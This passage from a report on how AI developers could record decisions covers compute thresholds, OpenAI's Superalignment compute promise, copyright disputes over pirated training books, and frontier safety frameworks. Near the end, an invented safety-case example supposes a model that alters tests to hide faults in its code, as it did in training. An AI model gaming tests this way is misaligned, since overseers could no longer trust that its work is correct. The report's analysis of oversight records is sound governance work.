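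Casper and colleagues, too, ask for an itemised list, with reasons for each exemption and estimate. They accept estimates when exact figures are unavailable, for instance when a developer buys answers from another company's model and cannot know how much compute produced them. The developer still knows exactly what it paid, which is one reason they want separate legal thresholds for cost and compute. A developer subject to only one threshold could avoid it by shifting its spending between human-written data, which is expensive but uses almost no compute, and machine-written data, which is cheap but uses a lot.

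They concede that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later helps several models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a simpler approach, a national register in which developers would enter the compute used for training, retraining and post-training, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly, so a model used only by the company's own staff might never appear in the register.

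### Thresholds as triggers for a record

American rules have mostly used a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the European figure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it as the reporting threshold for models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold and explicitly counts compute from later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. Biden's order also set a speed threshold for data centres of $10^{20}$ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a data centre with that capacity would take about 29 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP.

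A compute threshold is a practical trigger for a decision record because the developer can estimate compute before a run starts, when it has no test results. It makes sense to open the record when the plan shows that total compute will cross the threshold, and to leave a margin. The two counts for Llama 3.1 differ by about 16%, and a developer with a similar gap cannot be sure which side of the threshold it is on when it comes within 16% of it.

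Critics object that compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier and did worse on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

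*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. Regulators based their thresholds on compute when larger pretraining runs reliably produced better models and only a few rich companies could afford them. If capability comes from reasoning and other methods, more companies can reach the frontier, and the threshold may miss them. Caputo thought the European law could cover reasoning models only if regulators stretched its phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". This seems too pessimistic for RL, since RL changes the model's parameters and the recital is worded broadly. His argument is stronger for the compute a finished model uses to reason through a customer's question, which can greatly improve the answer but isn't included in any training total.

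Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Casper and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler (2024), who argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early, and can be verified by outsiders. The European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP also creates only a presumption. As Caputo explains, the European Commission can bring a model under the rules because of its capabilities and has to keep the criteria up to date. GPT-5 is a weaker counterexample to this limited use of compute, because both models were probably above the European threshold and, if so, were both covered by it.

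The objection does show that a small increase in compute is not proof of a small increase in risk. A decision record therefore has to use compute to measure the size of the decision and test results to assess the danger. Compute may also predict capability less well once companies have a legal reason to keep compute low.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders estimate

Developers that let anyone download their models often publish figures that let others estimate training compute. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which implies about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining. In 2025 the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba published parameter and token counts for Kimi K2 and Qwen3. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released that August. This comes to about $3 \times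 10^{24}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation, but that utilisation is a guess, and at 20% the estimate would be half as large.

The companies with the most capable models disclose less about them. OpenAI did not publish the total compute used to train GPT-5, and neither Anthropic nor Google published totals for the Claude and Gemini models they released in 2025. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Anthropic's stock market filings of autumn 2026 contain a lot of detail about what the company pays for compute, but little about how it uses that compute.

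For a closed model, outsiders have to estimate compute from leaked or inferred information, such as the size of a cluster, the months a company seems to have spent training, or the compute used by models with similar test scores. Small uncertainties in these inputs multiply into a wide range. Suppose an analyst knows a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second. She thinks the run lasted 60 to 120 days, used between half and all of the chips, and had a utilisation of 30–45%. Her lowest estimate is $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and her highest is $4.7 \times 10^{26}$, six times as much. Although she knows the exact number of chips, she cannot tell whether the model crossed the American threshold. In Epoch's public database of models, estimates labelled "confident" may be off by about a factor of three, and the others by much more.

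Estimates of a whole company's compute rest on firmer evidence, but they reveal little about the size of any one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses the total data-centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed to estimate that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The author is less certain about Anthropic, which had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 41 hours, so the number of chips puts almost no practical limit on how large any one run could have been.

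Amazon, Google and Microsoft use chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether those chips belong in the developer's total. The developer earns money from them but may have no power to move them to research. To check the compute total for a particular training run, an outsider would need that run's logs, perhaps with cryptographic protection against forgery.

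### What securities filings show

False statements in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring legal liability, so a prospectus is better evidence than a press release. Anthropic's prospectus is the first from a stand-alone developer of frontier models. As of November 2026, OpenAI had filed only confidentially, so the public could not compare the two companies' filings.

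Anthropic's figures changed considerably between versions. *Anthropic's \$518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. The draft put expected spending with six partners at \$518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for the six partners add up to almost exactly \$518 billion only if they include the maximum of \$84.5 billion for computing capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, although "or more" suggests that the total is a minimum. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI spending at 90 days' notice.

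Anthropic redacted the total for its computing commitments in the public filing of 26 October, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the total at \$782–807 billion by combining minimums, caps and estimates. By then the commitment to Microsoft had risen from \$31.4 billion to at least \$44.9 billion, and the ceiling for xAI, now SpaceXAI, had risen to \$120.5 billion. The regulator declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reported that the final prospectus listed about \$900.9 billion in committed spending on compute and infrastructure, with about \$70.7 billion due within twelve months.

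These are mostly promises to pay for future capacity. Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and that contracted capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US\$83 a share*, 2026). Past spending is closer to a record of use. Anthropic spent \$8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including \$2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least \$5.93 billion of the rest went on training, research and internal use, after allowing for free access to Claude. The amount spent on training alone is unknown. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between uses.

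Anthropic's compute bill is weak evidence about any one decision. If a chip as fast as an H100 cost \$2 an hour and ran at 40% utilisation, \$5.93 billion would buy about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Anthropic could have spent that on a single training run, on forty runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP, or on thousands of small experiments and its own staff's use of Claude. The \$2 price is an assumption and Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, but even with an accurate price, the bill would not show how Anthropic divided the compute.

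A company can also change how it uses hardware after buying it. xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster to train models. According to a brokerage report described in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design*, xAI has since moved its main training to a newer cluster. According to the article's headline, Anthropic is using Colossus 1 to serve its models. If the brokerage is right, a record that counted Colossus 1 as training compute when it was bought would now be wrong.

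Filings are more useful for catching contradictions. If a decision record describes a year of modest, steady training but filings show that the company's research compute grew fivefold over that year, an auditor has good reason to ask how the company used the additional compute.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A developer can also make a public commitment about how it will use its compute. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to this effort. Further down, it gave the period as "over the next four years" and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, with the new team as its main research bet.

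Readers immediately interpreted this differently. Gulf News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI says it is doubling down* reported it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described a team with 20% of OpenAI's compute and gave no date. The original wording is narrower than either, because it bases the amount on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

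OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team's work for the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, that its share in the company's quarterly budgets was much smaller, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, and one disputed the others' account of when the trouble began. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

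These accounts agree that the team got far less compute than people had expected, and Leike complained publicly under his own name. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant the latter, the share the *New Yorker* reported would have been on schedule. The four years do not end until July 2027, and work by other teams may also count. The wording allows this interpretation, but it is a generous one, given that the promise's main recipient no longer exists.

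The missing baseline is the amount of compute that OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, in chip-hours or FLOP, and whether "secured" included chips under contract that had not arrived. Suppose it was 50,000 chips for four years. On an even schedule, the promise would then amount to the use of 10,000 chips each year. If OpenAI later owned 500,000 chips, those 10,000 would be 2% of its fleet, and an employee could truthfully complain of that share even if the company was keeping its promise. The fleet is unlikely to have grown that much in the team's ten months, and Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the 2023 amount in any case, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat their comparison without knowing that amount.

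One line in a decision record on the day of the announcement would have supplied it. OpenAI could also have recorded its later decisions. According to Kahn, it reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so it probably made at least three budget decisions before it disbanded the team, and each refusal of extra chips was another decision. If OpenAI had recorded the amount requested, the amount granted and the reason each time, an auditor could have added up the compute the team received. OpenAI's chief executive and president answered Leike in public, thanking him and describing their approach to safety, but the passages Kahn quotes contain no figure for compute.

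## Recording decisions to take in training data

In the formula for training compute, a trillion tokens add the same amount whether a developer licensed them, copied them from public websites or downloaded them from a pirate library. Decisions to take in data therefore need their own entries. Copyright lawsuits in the United States have revealed several such decisions, with names and dates.

### What the entry contains

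One data decision mentioned at the start was a manager's exception that lets a team use scanned books even though nobody can settle who owns the rights. A full entry for that decision might look like the one below, which again uses invented people and figures. The company is the one that trains model K.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 3 million scanned books from a digitisation company that has closed. |
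| Means of acquisition | We bought the scans from the liquidator on 2 September 2025. They came with a catalogue of titles, authors and ISBNs. |
| Legal basis | Contracts with publishers cover 1.9 million books. Nobody can find contracts for the other 1.1 million. |
| Purpose | Training only. Staff may not use the scans as a reading library. |
| Options rejected | License the 1.1 million: we could identify an owner for only a third. Leave them out of everything: we would never learn whether they are worth paying for. |
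| Filters | Removed 400,000 duplicates and unreadable scans, 100,000 of them from the books without contracts. |
| Dataset versions | Books-4, 24 October 2025: 2.6 million books, 260 billion tokens. Books-5, 3 November 2025: only the 1.6 million with contracts, 160 billion tokens. |
| Exception | Priya Nair, head of data, 28 October 2025: the team may train test models on Books-4 until 30 June 2026. No released model may use it. Legal advice filed separately. |
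| Runs (added automatically) | Test run 12 used Books-4. Pretraining of model K used Books-5. |
| Deletion, added 2 July 2026 | We deleted the 1.1 million scans without contracts, with all cleaned and tokenised copies, because the exception had expired. We kept the catalogue and the file fingerprints. Approved by Priya Nair, checked by Tom Ashby of the storage team. |

A datasheet would describe Books-4 well, but it has no natural place for Nair's exception or for the deletion eight months later.

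The deletion field mentions copies because training creates many of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in a case against Anthropic, describes how a book in the company's library was copied to make a working copy, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, and then a version converted into tokens, which was copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate the total. A developer could therefore say it had deleted the books after removing them from its library, even if it still held the copies made from them.

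### Tracing a book to a model

Suppose a publisher asks in November 2026 whether the company trained model K on one of the publisher's novels. An auditor finds the novel's ISBN in the catalogue, among the books without contracts. The scan's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does, is on the file list for Books-4 but not the one for Books-5. The run log shows that only test run 12 used Books-4, so model K was not trained on this scan.

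The auditor also has to check whether another copy of the novel came in with a collection of web pages, and whether engineers had the test model write training text for model K. If they did, the novel would have influenced K indirectly, so the record must also link models to the datasets they helped to make.

A record of a decision to take in training data is useful only if the run log identifies the data more specifically than "books". When someone registers a dataset, the program that Ojewale and colleagues wrote gives it an identifier and logs its version, origin, number of rows and preprocessing. The developer can also include a fingerprint. Later entries about training can cite the same identifier, so an auditor can retrieve every entry about a dataset in chronological order. For training that uses human feedback, Ojewale and colleagues also want the record to cover where the feedback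 came from and which later runs used it.

Even an exact dataset version shows only what a run could have used. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists a collection called Books2, with 55 billion tokens, which supplied about 8% of the 300 billion tokens in the training run:

$$0.08 \times 300 \text{ billion} = 24 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The run therefore used less than half of Books2. An author whose novel was in the collection could not tell from the list of files whether the model was trained on the novel. To answer her, OpenAI would need a log of the order in which the run used the data, or the settings to reproduce that order.

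### Meta and LibGen

Thirteen authors sued Meta in 2023 for training its Llama models on their books. The fullest account of Meta's decision to train on them is Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 June 2025). He drew on internal messages and testimony, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

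Meta's staff badly wanted books, which are long, consistent and mostly well written. One employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". The company first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to \$100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training. Some ignored Meta's approaches, and only one named a price.

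In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers books free regardless of copyright. Meta planned to test whether such books improved its models and, if so, to license those or similar works. It decided to train on the LibGen copies in spring 2023, when the licensing talks were failing and after employees had escalated the question to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. It gave up on licences once it had confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books that certain publishers could offer. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries.

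This account covers several fields of a decision record, including the trigger, the options and the purpose of the first download, but it leaves unclear who made the decision. Judge Chhabria wrote that "Meta decided" after the escalation. According to an internal memo that became public in January 2025, the generative AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ". Zuckerberg may have given the approval or sent the question back to somebody else, and a field naming the decision's owner would have shown who decided.

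How Meta acquired the data turned out to matter as much as where it came from. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer may by default upload pieces of a file to strangers while still downloading the rest. An engineer wrote a script to stop uploads after each download finished, but it apparently didn't stop them during the download. The authors say that Meta must therefore have distributed some of the data. Meta replies that this doesn't prove it distributed any of their books. An entry that listed only "LibGen" as the source and "download" as the method would not have helped either side.

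Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training itself because the authors had presented no evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books. He wrote that the ruling bound only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's use lawful in general. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* then rejected a related claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because the copying counted as fair use on this evidence. The claim about uploading is still open. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* reports that, as of April 2026, the expert stage of evidence-gathering on that claim was due to close on 20 November 2026.

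### Anthropic's library

More names came out in the case that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in August 2024. In his fair use order of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies from LibGen that June. Mann knew both collections were pirated. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more copies from another pirate library, PiLiMi. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

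Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, "for legal reasons", but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to obtain books. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and discard the paper.

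Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, relays a *Washington Post* report that quotes an internal planning document for the company's book-scanning project, "Project Panama", unsealed in January 2026: "We don’t want it to be known that we are working on this." beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*, which relays the same report, puts the cost of buying and cutting up the books at tens of millions of dollars. The public learned the details about two years after the project began, and only because authors had sued.

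Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the printed copies that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library was not. Anthropic had planned to "store everything forever" and kept books that it had decided never to train on.

Two days later, Judge Chhabria disagreed about how far to separate downloading from training. He called Meta's trial download of LibGen a reasonable first step towards training and treated it as part of the same purpose, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). The facts also differed, because Anthropic kept its library for other uses too. The purpose of each copy mattered under both approaches, so a developer should record it before anyone has a reason to make it sound better than it was.

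Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, confirmed a payment of \$1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about \$3,000 each before costs, and the destruction of the pirated copies. The settlement avoided a trial over the pirated library but does not cover claims about what Claude writes or about Anthropic's later conduct. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reported that some authors and publishers who had opted out were still suing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported three appeals by 2 September 2026. Law firms filed two of them over fees. A class member filed the third in the wrong form, and the court told her to refile it.

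The final order also quotes a statement by Anthropic that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. The court did not test this statement, which doesn't mention Books3. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic trained several models on parts of both LibGen and PiLiMi, so the statement can be true only if none of those models was released commercially. To check it, an auditor would need the list of files in every dataset, the datasets used in every run, and the history of each released model, including any training text generated by an unreleased model.

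Anthropic had at least part of this information. It gave the authors a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Judge Alsup ruled.

The orders contain little evidence of how much any one source improved a model. Meta's employees called books the best resource they could think of, which is good evidence of what they believed. Anthropic trained with different subsets of pirated and purchased books to compare the results, but the fair-use order does not report what it found. A firm answer would require training two models that differ only in the source in question, and at full scale this would mean paying for the largest run twice. Ojewale and colleagues similarly note that their own logs establish the sequence of events but not what caused them. Even a perfect data entry could prove only that Books-4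 went into test run 12, not what effect it had.

### OpenAI's deleted books

The dispute over OpenAI concerns the last field in the entry. In 2022, before it released ChatGPT, the company deleted Books2 and a smaller collection, Books1. Authors suing OpenAI in federal court in New York say both came from LibGen. The GPT-3 paper described them only as "internet-based books corpora".

OpenAI first said it had deleted the collections because it no longer used them. When the authors asked for internal messages about the deletion, the company withdrew that explanation and argued that attorney-client privilege protected all of its reasons. This privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason and later call it privileged. She ordered the company to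 hand over messages, including some from a Slack channel once named "excise-libgen". OpenAI said it would appeal to the district judge, who can overturn the order.

Wang ruled only on access to evidence. As of that month, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law by making the collections or by deleting them. The channel's name suggests that somebody wanted LibGen material gone. The company may have been tidying up unused files, or it may have expected to be sued.

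A deletion entry from 2022 could have narrowed the dispute. American attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. A company can therefore record which files it deleted, when, and who authorised it, and keep the lawyer's advice in a separate file. The reason for the deletion is harder to record. If the company acted on legal advice, the honest entry is only "on legal advice". Adding a convenient business reason invites the same argument OpenAI had with the authors.

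A company can have good reason to delete pirated books. The Anthropic settlement requires it, and a book's copyright owner may want it above all. But a company that expects a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve evidence, and once the files are gone, an outsider has to rely on whatever else survives. The invented company therefore kept its catalogue and fingerprints, which contain none of the books' text but still show which books the company once had.

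### What the public gets in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

In the template, the developer gives the size of the training data in broad ranges, the kinds of content, and the sources by category: public datasets, licensed and other private data, data collected from websites, users' data, machine-generated data and other sources. The developer names a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images. For websites, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. It also describes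 how it respects copyright owners' opt-outs and how it removes illegal content. If it does further training, it must update this information, normally every six months.

The list gives rightsholders a starting point. A newspaper can check it for its own domain, which it could not do with GPT-3's "internet-based books corpora". But one of the size ranges for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could multiply its data a thousandfold and still report the same range. The template also has no field for who approved a source, which options were rejected, or which version of the dataset a particular run used.

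It would also have missed most of what the Bartz case revealed, because the duty covers only content used to train a model that is on the market. If Anthropic's statement about its released models is accurate, a truthful summary for any of them could leave out the millions of LibGen and PiLiMi files, even though acquiring and keeping those files led to the \$1.5 billion settlement. Turvey's scanned books would probably be described in a few sentences under other sources.

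Some of the earliest summaries came from developers that had already published most of their training data or the methods for rebuilding it. Hugging Face published a summary in 2025 for SmolLM3, a small open model it had released shortly before the duty began, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus, another open model, published one the same year. These summaries are therefore poor evidence of how much a secretive company will put in the same form.

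### Reasons to disclose less

The AI Act accepts that trade secrets limit what a summary should contain, and this concern is reasonable for data. Anthropic spent time and compute finding out which mixtures of books worked best, and a competitor that knew the exact mixture could skip those experiments. A complete list of files could also expose people, for example by showing that a dataset included posts from a small forum for patients with a rare disease.

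Companies also have legal reasons to say less about their training data. Meta named Books3 in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and authors who sued the company that July relied on the disclosure. The Llama 2 paper, published the same month, described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. It came out too soon after the lawsuit to show that the lawsuit caused the change, but other developers could easily see the risk in naming a source.

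These are good reasons not to publish every entry, but much weaker reasons not to keep the entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a developer publish a signed pointer made up of a reference to an entry in its private log, a fingerprint of the data or model, and a few harmless facts. The pointer tells competitors almost nothing, but a regulator who later requests the entry can use it to check that the document supplied is the one the developer pointed to.

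An independent body could also use a confidential record to answer rightsholders' questions. It could compare a publisher's list of ISBNs with the developer's catalogues and report which books went into which released models, without revealing anything else. Matching fingerprints would not be enough, because two scans of the same novel are different files. The settlement suggests that matching by title and number is feasible for books. According to the court's final order, the parties used catalogue data and ISBNs to connect books to copyright registrations, and the resulting list covers nearly half a million works. Web pages have no such numbers and often change or disappear, so the same service would be much less reliable for them.

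The drawback of confidentiality is that the record helps only those with the power to demand it. Even the writers suing Anthropic, who could seek documents through the court, lost access to the spreadsheet, at least for a time. But its absence did not help Anthropic when Judge Alsup ruled. Anthropic had to prove its claim of fair use, so he held the gaps in the evidence against the company.

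## Recording decisions to deploy, inside the company and outside it

A developer can widen access to a finished model without adding compute or data. It can give the model to its own staff, a few trusted customers, the public, or anyone who wants to download it. It can also give the model more tools or relax its safeguards. The rules for these decisions come mainly from the developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment. Frameworks also set out what staff must write before a model can move to the next stage, so they are a good guide to which records should exist inside a company.

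### OpenAI's reports and reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it promises to have them during development too.

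Two internal documents support the decision. The Capabilities Report contains the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and the limits of the information.

| Permission for | Document under the framework |
|---|---|
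| Continued training | A Capabilities Report on an unfinished version, if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release |
| Internal deployment | A Capabilities Report, if the system is an agent that substantially advances the frontier; a Safeguards Report for large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity |
| Limited access | The same reports as for general release, though the safeguards may include vetting the users |
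| General release | A Capabilities Report; a Safeguards Report if the model has reached High; published test results and reasons, usually in a system card |
| Wider access or weaker safeguards | New reports, if the change means that the old ones no longer reasonably apply |

The same people review and decide at every point. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company, reads the reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

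The advisory group has less power than this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". One argument for this arrangement is that it leaves one person responsible and lets the company act quickly in an emergency. Because the group can be bypassed or overruled, a decision record has to state whether it saw the reports, what it recommended, and whether the chief executive followed the advice. If the chief executive designated somebody else to decide, the record has to name that person. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The people who write the reports can also change, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes one such reorganisation.

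The roles are less clear in the staged safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November 2026. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. Because of the word "may", readers can't tell whether either body saw a particular decision.

The record of a limited release should state which safeguards depend on the limit, because the argument that the model is safe can depend on who has access. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may argue that a dangerous model is safe enough because its users are trustworthy, with identity checks as evidence. If OpenAI gave a model to 100 vetted security companies on that basis, opening it to the public would add users and remove the reason for thinking that the first release was safe.

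OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the competitor has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The internal entry should identify the competing model and the relaxed safeguard, so that a reader could check the public announcement against it.

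In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. The policy adopts the European code's requirement for a written justification of a model's risks, including the conditions in which that justification would fail. It makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for legal compliance, and refers readers to the older framework for the details of who decides.

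The two policies also define severe harm differently. The newer one includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion of damage, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An "acceptable" risk of severe harm could therefore mean very different things under each policy, so an entry that uses the term has to cite the policy and its version. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

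### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to delay dangerous development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic promised instead to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with its plans for reducing risk, and periodic Risk Reports that outsiders would review.

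Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the report includes threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. For large advances in capability, the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, have a chance to refuse under the policy. Thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time.

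Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how quickly the policy changed. Since the previous report, the company had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It had also changed its rules on the dates reports cover, redactions, and who reviews the reports. An auditor judging a decision from March 2026 would therefore need the policy as it stood that month.

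Risk Reports are also too infrequent to record each deployment. If staff start using a model a week after one report, the next may come months later. The report does describe, in about one page, a separate review before internal deployment, and Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model. A complete internal record would connect these documents by giving the date of each permission and the evidence available on that date.

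Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is closer to what an auditor needs because it keeps the original text of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" of success. The archive shows that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. A reader can compare the forecast with the outcome, although Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

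Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Staff test models against "critical capability levels", with a lower alert threshold for early warning. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

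The second version left approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. Readers can see what kind of body decides, but the record of a particular release would still have to name the council and the people who voted. Google publishes model cards, and when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published a separate report on the tests under its safety framework.

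What a company calls a release can affect when it publishes documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its first model card about three weeks later. Google's position was that documentation would come with general availability, but people outside the company could already use the model in March. A decision record avoids this argument if it gives the number and type of users, whatever the company calls the release.

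### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

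The parts are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, and the evidence is usually a set of test results or observations. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.

For example, suppose that after Helen Garside ended RL run 7, the invented company that trains model K wants 300 engineers to use K for 30 days on internal software tools, without internet access. It expects about 10,000 coding tasks. The main worry is that K will alter a test to hide a fault in its program, as it did during training. The safety case has to show that this use is safe enough.

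| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
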